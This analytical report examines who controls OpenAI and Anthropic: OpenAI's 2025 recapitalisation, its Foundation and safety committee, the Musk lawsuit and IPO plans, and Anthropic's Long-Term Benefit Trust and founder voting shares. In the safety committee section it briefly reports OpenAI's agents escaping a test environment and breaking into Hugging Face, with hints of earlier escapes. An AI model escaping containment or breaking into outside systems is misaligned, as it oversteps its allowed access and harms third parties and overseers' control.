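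The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder whose only power over the company was its votes. Its board could not have dismissed Altman again. Press reports in January 2025 valued its proposed stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that this was between 9% and 19% of OpenAI, depending on which of two valuations one uses.

Delaware Department of Justice officials began reviewing OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control when news of it first came out, on 9 October 2024. A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general in April 2025. On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Delaware attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by its attorney general and California's, and OpenAI also cited its discussions with them. But on 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers told California in *Response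 to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

OpenAI kept nonprofit control but removed the caps on investors' profits. Altman told staff that the caps had made sense when a single AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. Competition does tend to push profits down, and if it kept every investor's return below the cap, removing the cap would cost the nonprofit nothing. But removing it would then be worth little to investors too, and some of them cared a great deal about the restructuring. SoftBank disclosed in 2025 that it could cut its planned investment from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

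### The recapitalisation of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The Foundation received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued the stake at $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

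| Stage | Who could remove the people in charge | What investors could earn | The nonprofit's financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, 2015 | The nonprofit's directors | Nothing; they were donors | All of OpenAI's assets |
| Capped-profit company, 2019 | The nonprofit's directors | At most 100 times their money in the first round | About 2% by 2023, plus all profits above the caps |
| December 2024 plan | The new company's shareholders | No limit | Reportedly $30 billion of shares |
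| May 2025 plan | The nonprofit | No limit | Shares, amount not yet settled |
| PBC, October 2025 | The Foundation, and shareholders within limits | No limit | 26% of the shares, plus the warrant |

Microsoft also renegotiated its rights. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its hold on OpenAI's cloud business, but that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. Microsoft's other rights no longer exclude AGI, according to Not For Private Gain, so the nonprofit has lost its freedom to keep AGI off the market.

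#### What the end of the cap was worth

A much simplified example shows who gained from swapping the caps for a 26% stake. Suppose a company's only investor put in $10 million, with returns capped at 100 times that amount, and its parent charity owned only the right to profits beyond the cap. The charity then exchanges this right for 26% of the shares.

| Total profits paid out | Charity's part under the cap | Charity's part with 26% of the shares |
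|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Nothing | $130 million |
| $1 billion | Nothing | $260 million |
| $1.35 billion | $350 million | $350 million |
| $10 billion | $9 billion | $2.6 billion |
| $100 billion | $99 billion | $26 billion |

The charity gains from the exchange if profits are below about $1.35 billion, or 1.35 times the most the investor could have received under the cap. Above that it loses, and at $100 billion in profits the exchange moves $73 billion from the charity to the investor.

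OpenAI's real finances differ in that it had many investors with different caps, the nonprofit already owned about 2%, and the warrant would return some of the gains if the share price rose far enough. The same trade-off still applies. The Foundation gained if OpenAI turns out to be an ordinary success and probably lost if it becomes as valuable as its leaders have sometimes predicted. Outsiders can't calculate the valuation at which the Foundation's gain becomes a loss without knowing the caps and the size of the warrant.

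### How the wording of the mission changed

American charities describe their mission each year on a public tax return, and OpenAI's description has changed several times. On its return for 2016, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to help the world build safe AI, to work as part of a larger community and to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". By the 2018 return, it had removed the passage about community and sharing. In 2022, OpenAI described its mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". On its return for 2024, filed in 2025, it wrote only that its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

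The last change removed the word "safely" and the phrase about financial return. Critics focused on the loss of "safely", but a charity's legal purpose is defined by its certificate of incorporation, not the description on its tax return. In its agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI promised to keep the purpose in its certificate unchanged through the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general described that purpose as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. The new wording also closely follows the 2018 Charter.

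The loss of the phrase about financial return reflects a change in how OpenAI was funded. While donors paid for its work, OpenAI could plausibly claim that it did not need to make a profit. By 2025 it had shareholders who expected a return, and the phrase would have been false.

### The conditions that Delaware and California set

Both attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for about 20 commitments. California's Rob Bonta had investigated for a year and a half and said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). His agreement is a signed contract that neither side can end alone, and a San Francisco court settles any dispute over it.

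#### Power over directors

The Foundation holds Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell itself or its main assets, or issue most kinds of new shares that carry a vote on directors.

Other shareholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote, and they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This would have been difficult in October 2025, when they held 74% of the shares. If each share carries one vote, they would have needed about nine-tenths of those shares to reach two-thirds without the Foundation. Microsoft alone could have blocked a removal by siding with the Foundation or abstaining. If a removal succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacements. The threat of removal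 could still make directors reluctant to oppose something most investors want, and it grows as OpenAI issues new shares and the Foundation's percentage falls.

The Foundation could also give its control away. California's agreement protects the Foundation's powers only "so long as" it holds the Class N shares, and lets its board decide whether to give up those shares. The Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to an amendment that weakens the shares. The state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal, but the agreement gives it no veto. To stop a deal, the state would have to persuade a court that the directors were breaching their duties.

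#### The safety committee

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest powers in the agreements. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. A contract gives it an "effective approval right" over what the company does on safety and security. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, but he may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The company must also give him the information its directors get.

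According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had resisted. His testimony is good evidence that the committee does some work, because he was under oath and had taken part in the decisions. He did not name the models or give the reasons, so it is hard to tell whether the committee has ever insisted on something that cost OpenAI much money.

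OpenAI also hasn't published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers, so outsiders don't know which decisions count as "safety and security". Releasing a dangerous model clearly counts, but lobbying against a safety law might not. If it doesn't, the directors could weigh shareholders' profits as well as the mission when deciding whether to lobby.

The company must give the Foundation whatever staff and technology it reasonably needs for its mission, for free, and if they disagree about how much, the Foundation's board decides. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to oversee the company. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so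 he may not have meant to describe the committee's role. Even so, the committee's members are part-time directors who would need help to check the work of a company with thousands of employees.

The committee's limits have mattered more since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, but it has not disclosed whether the committee knew about earlier escapes.

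#### Deadlines and enforcement

OpenAI had a year, ending in late October 2026, to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Its first public annual report on progress towards the mission was also due in late October. By September, it had neither appointed the director nor published the report. It had appointed two new directors in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but they joined the company's board as well as the Foundation's. They also run companies that buy from OpenAI, which gives them a possible conflict of interest.

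California sued the Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not charity law. The state could have brought such a claim against an ordinary company, so the case may reveal little about how well the 2025 conditions work. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major laboratory had found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

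### Did the nonprofit lose control?

Critics argue that the nonprofit no longer runs the business and only appoints the people who do. Under the 2019 structure, it could overrule the company on anything, from prices to partnerships. It now has direct authority only over safety and security, and the company's directors may balance the mission against profit in other matters. The nonprofit's power to appoint directors is also a weaker check when nearly all its own directors sit on the company's board, because they are unlikely to dismiss themselves over plans they approved there.

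The warrant adds a financial conflict that the old structure lacked. The Foundation gets extra shares only if OpenAI's share price rises tenfold by the deadline, so its directors might prefer a faster release even when a slower one would be safer for the public. The old right to profits above the caps could also have tempted them, but it had no deadline.

Not For Private Gain, which campaigned against the restructuring, called the final terms a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan. It welcomed the rule that only the mission may guide safety decisions. It also welcomed the survival of the Charter, including the promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it. But OpenAI did not write that promise into the company's certificate of incorporation, which makes it harder to enforce.

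OpenAI can answer that the Foundation is now far richer and still chooses the board. Its stake rose from about 2% of the shares to 26% and was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. The Foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society against risks from AI. It can sell shares or borrow against them to pay for this, whereas it might never have received profits above the caps. OpenAI said the stake and warrant together put the Foundation in line to become the largest long-term beneficiary of its success.

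So far the Foundation has spent slowly. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, or about 0.5% of what it owns. US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% a year, which would be $10 billion for OpenAI's Foundation, but the Foundation isn't subject to that rule. If AGI is as close as Altman believes, money the Foundation spends in the 2040s may come too late to do much good.

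The critics are right that the nonprofit's legal control became weaker. The practical effect is less clear, because the nonprofit's board had used its old power over the chief executive only once, in 2023, and had to reverse its decision within days after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Employees could still make that threat under the 2025 terms, but the terms do give the Foundation's safety committee a smaller power, which it has used without a staff revolt.

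### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024 for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He asked the court to direct $150 billion to a charitable trust, remove Altman and reverse the 2025 restructuring, which OpenAI carried out while the case was under way.

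#### Did Musk's donations carry conditions?

Donors create a charitable trust when they give money for a particular purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. A hospital that accepts $1 million for a children's ward, for example, can't spend it on a car park, though it can use a gift made without conditions for anything that serves the hospital's purpose. Musk therefore had to prove that he had given money on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a charity of a certain kind.

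OpenAI denied that Musk had donated on condition that it stayed a charity. Its lawyers told the court that no binding agreement required it to remain purely nonprofit, and that advanced AI cost too much to develop on donations, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk himself had demanded control and tried to fold OpenAI into Tesla. If he was willing to put OpenAI inside a car company, it is harder to believe that he had set such a condition, though he may have been promised that it would stay a charity and later tried to renegotiate.

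Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that he also confronted Brockman with another journal entry, in which Brockman called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out. The entry suggests that Brockman felt OpenAI owed Musk something, but not necessarily that the two had agreed on terms.

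#### The verdict on timing

The jury did not have to decide who was right about this, because the law limits how long people can wait to sue. Musk had three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Counting back from his suit, the cut-offs were August 2021 and August 2022 respectively, and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. A claim was too late if he had suffered the harm before its cut-off and by then knew, or should have known, about it.

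OpenAI pointed out that Musk had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. He claimed that this deal removed the profit caps, but OpenAI was still describing its structure as capped-profit when it announced the end of the caps in May 2025. Musk also weakened his case by testifying that he had left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit company and refused him a fair share of it. This meant he knew about the plan years before the cut-off dates.

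The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed all the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Before the trial, she had refused to dismiss the case on the same ground because the two sides disputed the facts about timing.

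Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, was wrong to tell reporters that they had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts". Musk also exaggerated when he wrote that nobody who followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. The verdict doesn't bind the attorneys general, and California's agreement with OpenAI expressly reserves the state's rights.

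#### The appeal

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. An appeal would be difficult because appeal judges rarely overturn findings of fact. Gonzalez Rogers said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). If Musk won, he would probably get another trial rather than a ruling that OpenAI had done wrong.

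It is not clear that Musk has filed an appeal in his lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit. Some reports of an appeal concern a different lawsuit, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres. In July IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reported that xAI had appealed in that case, but said only that Musk had vowed to appeal in the nonprofit case.

### The delayed stock market listing

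The verdict removed one obstacle to selling OpenAI's shares to the public. PYMNTS reported on 10 June 2026 that Altman had told employees to expect a listing within the next year (*OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO 'Within the Next Year'*, 2026). Three months later he ruled out 2026, saying that concerns about safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). He said OpenAI needed to work out what safety would require and how companies and governments could cooperate on it.

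Altman's reason makes sense, because a company that has just told investors how fast it will grow may find it harder to pause a model. OpenAI had paused some of its training that summer after the Hugging Face attack. Altman added that OpenAI had put up with its "incredibly complicated structure" for moments like this, when it might have to act against its shareholders' interests.

But safety can't be the whole explanation. The New York Times had reported in June, the month before the attack, that the company was leaning towards waiting until 2027. A major consideration was SpaceX's share offering, after which the shares rose and quickly fell back. War with Iran had also unsettled markets. These reasons don't contradict Altman's, but OpenAI had commercial grounds to wait before it cited safety.

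OpenAI still expects to go public. Brockman told a Wall Street Journal conference in November that he thought it would be ready in 2027, according to Perez's *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*. In a memo on 3 December, he told staff to prepare for the scrutiny that listed companies face and called revenue OpenAI's "most important business metric". Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reports that he also urged them to resist any pressures that "get in the way of the mission". OpenAI may have needed to refocus on revenue anyway. The Wall Street Journal reported that its annualised revenue had stayed near $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, about 20% below its internal goal.

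The Foundation could keep control of OpenAI after a listing, since its Class N shares could remain in place while the public bought ordinary ones. Investors might press OpenAI to weaken the Class N rights before they buy. OpenAI would need the Foundation's consent to do that, and California would get 21 days' notice. OpenAI has not said publicly whether the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will stay the same after a listing, though its prospectus would have to describe both.

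## Who controls Anthropic, and can its trust enforce the mission?

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written most of OpenAI's Charter, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. When they started Anthropic in 2021, they made it a public benefit corporation (PBC) rather than putting a charity in control of it, as OpenAI had. A PBC's directors must consider the public as well as investors, but shareholders normally elect them, and shareholders who care mostly about profit can elect directors who agree with them. In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to take much of that choice away from shareholders.

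### The trust as Anthropic announced it

The trust has seats for five trustees, who are not allowed to have a financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic gave the trust a special class of shares, Class T, which earns no profit but lets the trust elect directors. The aim was to commit the company to safety while still letting investors make money, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

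Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees: Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher; Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action; and Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US.

The trust's power was to grow in steps until it could elect a majority of the board. The last step would come in May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised money so quickly that the trust reached the last step in November 2024.

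Anthropic also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, which it called a "failsafe". There is a good reason to have one, because trustees who choose their own successors could stray from the mission and nobody else could replace them. But shareholders might also use it to take away the trust's power as soon as the trust did something costly.

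### What critics wanted to see

Outsiders could not judge the failsafe in 2023 because Anthropic hadn't published the size of the supermajority, who held the voting shares, or the trust agreement, which sets out what the trustees may do. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, from AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI developers' safety practices, listed these gaps and raised another concern, that the agreement lets the company and some long-standing shareholders "enforce" the trust.

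That provision is probably less alarming than it sounds. Most trusts have beneficiaries who can sue trustees for breaking the rules. A purpose trust like this one has none, so its founders must give someone else the right to sue.

In 2024 AI Lab Watch obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware. It set out two ways for shareholders to approve a change to the trust's powers from November 2025:

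- holders of 85% of the general votes agree, not counting the trust's own shares or non-voting preferred shares
- holders of 75% of the founders' voting common shares, half of the Series A preferred shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares agree

Until then, lower thresholds applied, such as 75% instead of 85% on the first route. Either way, three-quarters of the board also had to agree. Amazon and Google had supplied most of the $7 billion Anthropic raised in the year before Time's 2024 article, but Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, said that neither held voting shares, so they couldn't help to reach either threshold.

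The board vote protected the trust better than the shareholder vote did. Three-quarters of a five-member board is four directors, so once the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of its own choices would have had to vote to weaken it.

### The empty seats

The trust was slow to use its power.

| Date | Directors the trust could elect | Directors it had elected who were serving |
|---|---|---|
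| September 2023 | One, under the original plan | None |
| May 2024 | One of five | One: Jay Kreps |
| November 2024 | Three of five | One |
| May 2025 | A majority | Two, with Reed Hastings |
| April 2026 | Four of seven | Four, with Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan |
| 22 May to at least 7 October 2026 | Four of seven | Three, after Kreps left |

The trust therefore had the right to choose a majority for about 17 months before it did so. It then kept that majority for 38 days, until Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, stepped down on 22 May. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that his seat was still empty in early October, and presumed that he had left over a conflict of interest. Anthropic did not announce who had appointed Liddell, and loops concluded by elimination that the trust had.

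The trust was also slow to replace its own members. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid a conflict with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 for a government post. By the end of May 2024 the trustees had replaced neither, though they were the two trustees who knew the most about AI.

The empty board seat mattered because Anthropic spent that summer redesigning its ownership. The board was left with six directors, and the three chosen by the trust could no longer outvote the other three. The chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest.

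### The founders' share

Anthropic's first confidential draft of its prospectus gave the founders no special share, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Citing two unnamed sources, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing to give its leaders extra votes for the first time. A month later Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The public prospectus of 26 October confirmed that the founders would get voting control.

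Two of the six directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, stood to gain votes from this change. Under Delaware law, a board must approve a change to the certificate before shareholders vote on it, so the Amodeis had a conflict of interest like Altman's over Helion, though they stood to gain power rather than money. Asking shareholders was a real safeguard, but it would have been stronger if holders other than the founders had approved the plan in a separate vote.

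Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
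| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides. If there is no majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the other shareholders. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes are counted in favour too.

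The founders' control has no expiry date, but Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that it ends when fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days. If exactly three remained and a simple majority of them were still enough, two people would direct more than half of the general vote. A founder could give away 98% of their shares and still take part.

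Once the Class F share disappears, Anthropic will divide its directors into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to Reuters' account in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A buyer would then have to win several annual elections to replace the directors whom shareholders elect. Companies used to adopt such boards to discourage hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since gone back to electing every director each year.

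#### Does the trust choose all four directors?

Accounts differ on whether the trust can fill all four of its seats on its own or needs someone's consent for the fourth. If it needs consent, the trustees can fill only three of the seven seats themselves and can't be sure of a majority.

The evidence favours the view that the trustees can choose directors freely. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the directors, and it didn't mention anyone whose consent the trustees need. After reading the certificate that Anthropic amended in September, loops also counted four seats as the trust's to fill. But the word "generally" leaves room for exceptions. The certificate also implies that the trust is a party to a voting agreement, which was still secret in early October, and loops warned that this agreement might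 require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

### Who would have to agree to dismiss the chief executive?

Suppose Amodei wants to release a model that the trustees consider dangerous, and they lose confidence in him. They can't dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They have to act through the board:

1. The trustees make sure that the trust's four seats are full. If a director they elected refuses to act, they can remove and replace that person.
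2. At least four of the seven directors vote to dismiss Amodei. The trust's four are enough, even if both Amodeis and the remaining director object.
3. The founders can't use their Class F share to reverse the decision, because it carries no vote on the trust's directors.

With Kreps's seat empty, the trust's three directors would probably need a fourth vote to remove Dario Amodei as chief executive. That vote would have to come from one of the Amodeis or from Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred shareholders elected before the listing. A three-three tie would leave Dario Amodei in his job, even if his conflict of interest stopped him from breaking it. If he stayed out of the meeting, three votes out of five might be enough under Delaware's default rules.

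When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked Israel whether the same could happen there. He said it couldn't, which was true at the time because the trust had not yet elected any directors. The trust can now choose a board that could dismiss Anthropic's chief executive.

### Who would have to agree to remove the trust?

On the newsletter writer Mowshowitz's (2026) reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can overrule the trust together, but neither group can do so alone. This is probably a large part of why employees have Class E shares, which vote on few other matters.

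The 85% threshold is a poor guide to the listed company because it comes from the old certificate, which excluded the trust's shares from the count and predated the Class F share. If Anthropic had kept the threshold and counted Class F votes, the founders could have blocked any change, but to make one they would have needed about 70% of the Class A votes in addition to their Class F votes. If Class F votes were not counted, the founders would have had only the votes on their own Class A shares. Applying the 85% figure to the listed company therefore requires evidence that the threshold survived and that Class F votes count toward it.

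In the September certificate, loops found nothing that let shareholders override the trust without its consent, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement. That agreement was still unpublished, though loops thought Anthropic might release it as part of the listing.

Giving employees a formal say makes the trust's position look more like that of OpenAI's old board, which backed down when staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat, and with the founders' support they could also vote against the trust. Many of them own shares that would lose value if the trust stopped a profitable model. If the trustees expected to lose the vote, they might not try to stop the model.

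The trustees would still have a chance to act first. Anthropic must notify the trust before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or transferring a majority of the shares. The 2024 certificate gave them five days to respond to a transfer of shares with half the voting power. That is long enough to replace directors if the trustees have candidates ready, but they took months to fill ordinary vacancies.

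Anthropic also planned for the loss of the trust's share. Reuters reported that even if the share passed to someone who didn't support the mission, directors would have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions. But directors of a public benefit corporation have so much discretion in balancing interests that the choice of directors probably matters more than those provisions.

### What the founders own

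At the end of September 2026, each founder held between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The count includes some options and unvested stock and, for Dario Amodei, shares he may vote on other people's behalf. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 on 19 November, and they opened at $111.50.

| | One founder, roughly | All seven |
|---|---|---|
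| Class A shares | 243 million | 1.7 billion |
| Value at the $83 offer price | $20 billion | $141 billion |
| Value at the $111.50 opening price | $27 billion | $190 billion |
| Left at the offer price after giving away 80% | $4 billion | $28 billion |

The seven together own about a tenth of the company. Four of them, with a combined stake of less than 6%, are enough to direct the Class F share.

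Amodei's conflict of interest is therefore close to Brockman's and unlike Altman's. A safety decision that cut the share price by a tenth would cost him about $2 billion on paper at the offer price. Like any owner, he must weigh that loss when he decides whether to delay a model.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they keep the pledge, they will give up more money than almost anyone ever has. The pledge reduces their conflict of interest but doesn't end it, because $4 billion is still a large amount to have in one company, and founders who want to fund good causes also benefit from a higher share price. Outsiders can verify the pledge only as the founders give the shares away.

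Anthropic has set aside 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, in its Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth around $70 billion at the offer price. They have no general vote, so setting them aside didn't weaken the founders' control.

The offering gave insiders another interest in the share price. Anthropic wrote on the cover of its October prospectus that existing shareholders would sell alongside the company and keep the proceeds, but it left the number of shares blank. A director who sells in an offering helps decide what goes in the prospectus and benefits if it attracts buyers. Readers can check the final prospectus for who sold and how much. Lock-ups, which The Legal 500 described as staged, limit how soon insiders can sell the rest of their shares.

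### Directors and trustees with other jobs

Hastings, Anthropic's lead independent director, co-founded Netflix and has served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). His past seats at competitors need not be a problem, but any shares he kept in them would be. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. If it bought access to Claude or worked with Anthropic on drugs, he would need to stay out of Anthropic's side of the deal, just as Altman should have stayed out of OpenAI's dealings with Helion.

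Narasimhan and Liddell, a former Trump White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Both have experience running large organisations, but neither has made a career in AI safety, so they must depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff tell them.

Daniela Amodei has the most obvious conflict on the board. She is Anthropic's president, chairs the board that supervises her brother, and sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to control nominations. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic is exempt, and it used the exemption to put her on the committee. The trust's power to elect directors has therefore helped a founder influence who joins the board, though the trust still elects its own four directors. All members of the audit and compensation committees are independent.

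After the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, the trust had four members and one vacancy:

- Shah, the chair, who runs a global health charity
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Stubbs, a Harvard professor who also advises the US government on security

None of the trustees may profit from Anthropic's shares, a much stricter rule than OpenAI's Foundation applies to most of its directors. But trustees can have other interests. Matheny thought that running a policy institute could conflict with being a trustee, and Fontaine runs one now. Shah's charity works in a field that wealthy donors often support, and Anthropic's founders plan to give away more than $100 billion. There is no sign that they have promised his charity anything, but the trust could still remove doubt by publishing a rule on gifts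 to trustees' organisations.

In the prospectus, Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise. None of the four trustees is known mainly for AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees need to recognise when management's assurances are too weak, though they don't need to test models themselves.

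### Investors that are also suppliers and rivals

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, sell computing to Anthropic and develop their own AI models. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) reported that Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $350 billion in November, after major deals with Nvidia and Microsoft. Nvidia makes AI chips, and Microsoft rents out computing and is OpenAI's largest outside shareholder. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic has also done business with Meta and SpaceX. Both train competing models.

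Amazon's and Google's ties to Anthropic resemble Microsoft's to OpenAI, since a supplier with a minority stake in a customer still gains by charging it more. In 2024 Google and Amazon each owned less than 15% of Anthropic, according to an unnamed person familiar with the matter. As a safeguard, Anthropic doesn't let Class N shareholders elect directors, so Amazon and Google can't apply the pressure that voting shareholders can.

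But Amazon and Google can influence Anthropic without votes, because it can't easily find other suppliers on their scale. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments may also limit the trust more than any shareholder does. If the trustees chose directors who favoured a long pause, Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips and data centres or renegotiate the contracts.

The rules for related-party deals may not reveal everything about these relationships. The 5% threshold in Item 404 applies to voting shares, so a company that holds only Class N shares might fall outside it, however large its stake. Anthropic would still have to describe its most important contracts, but perhaps not every deal with an investor.

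### Does the design protect the mission or the founders?

Anthropic defends its control structure by arguing that someone must be able to refuse profit for the sake of safety. In its prospectus it called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It warned that the structure could deter an unwanted merger and make it harder for shareholders to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Both effects are advantages to someone who worries that investors will push for a reckless release. The founders' voting share also adds a second check on a sale of the company, which normally needs approval from both the board and shareholders. The trust's directors could stop the founders from selling, and the founders could stop a badly chosen board from doing so.

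Founder control isn't necessarily bad for investors either. Lichtenberg cited figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one share class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But successful founders may simply be better placed to demand extra votes, and share prices don't measure whether a company kept its promises to the public.

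The main argument against this defence is that the trust could already resist shareholders. Its four directors could refuse a merger or a change to the certificate, and no public investor could remove them. The founders' share added little to that protection, but it let the founders decide who held the other three seats, including the one that preferred shareholders used to fill, and defeat any shareholder proposal they disliked. Mowshowitz expects the founders to "largely run Anthropic indefinitely". The first draft of the prospectus also suggests that Anthropic could have gone public with the trust alone.

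The founders' share mainly secures their own control. That control also protects the mission as long as they put it first. They may well do so, since they left OpenAI over safety and have promised most of their wealth to charity. The trust matters most if they stop putting the mission first or misjudge a danger. The trustees can then replace most of the board, but they must find willing directors quickly and keep the founders and staff from overruling them.

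The trust is not publicly known to have changed any decision by Anthropic's management. Its known actions are appointments, which may have influenced the company in ways outsiders can't see. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. No trustee publicly objected. The trustees may have agreed with the change or argued against it in private.

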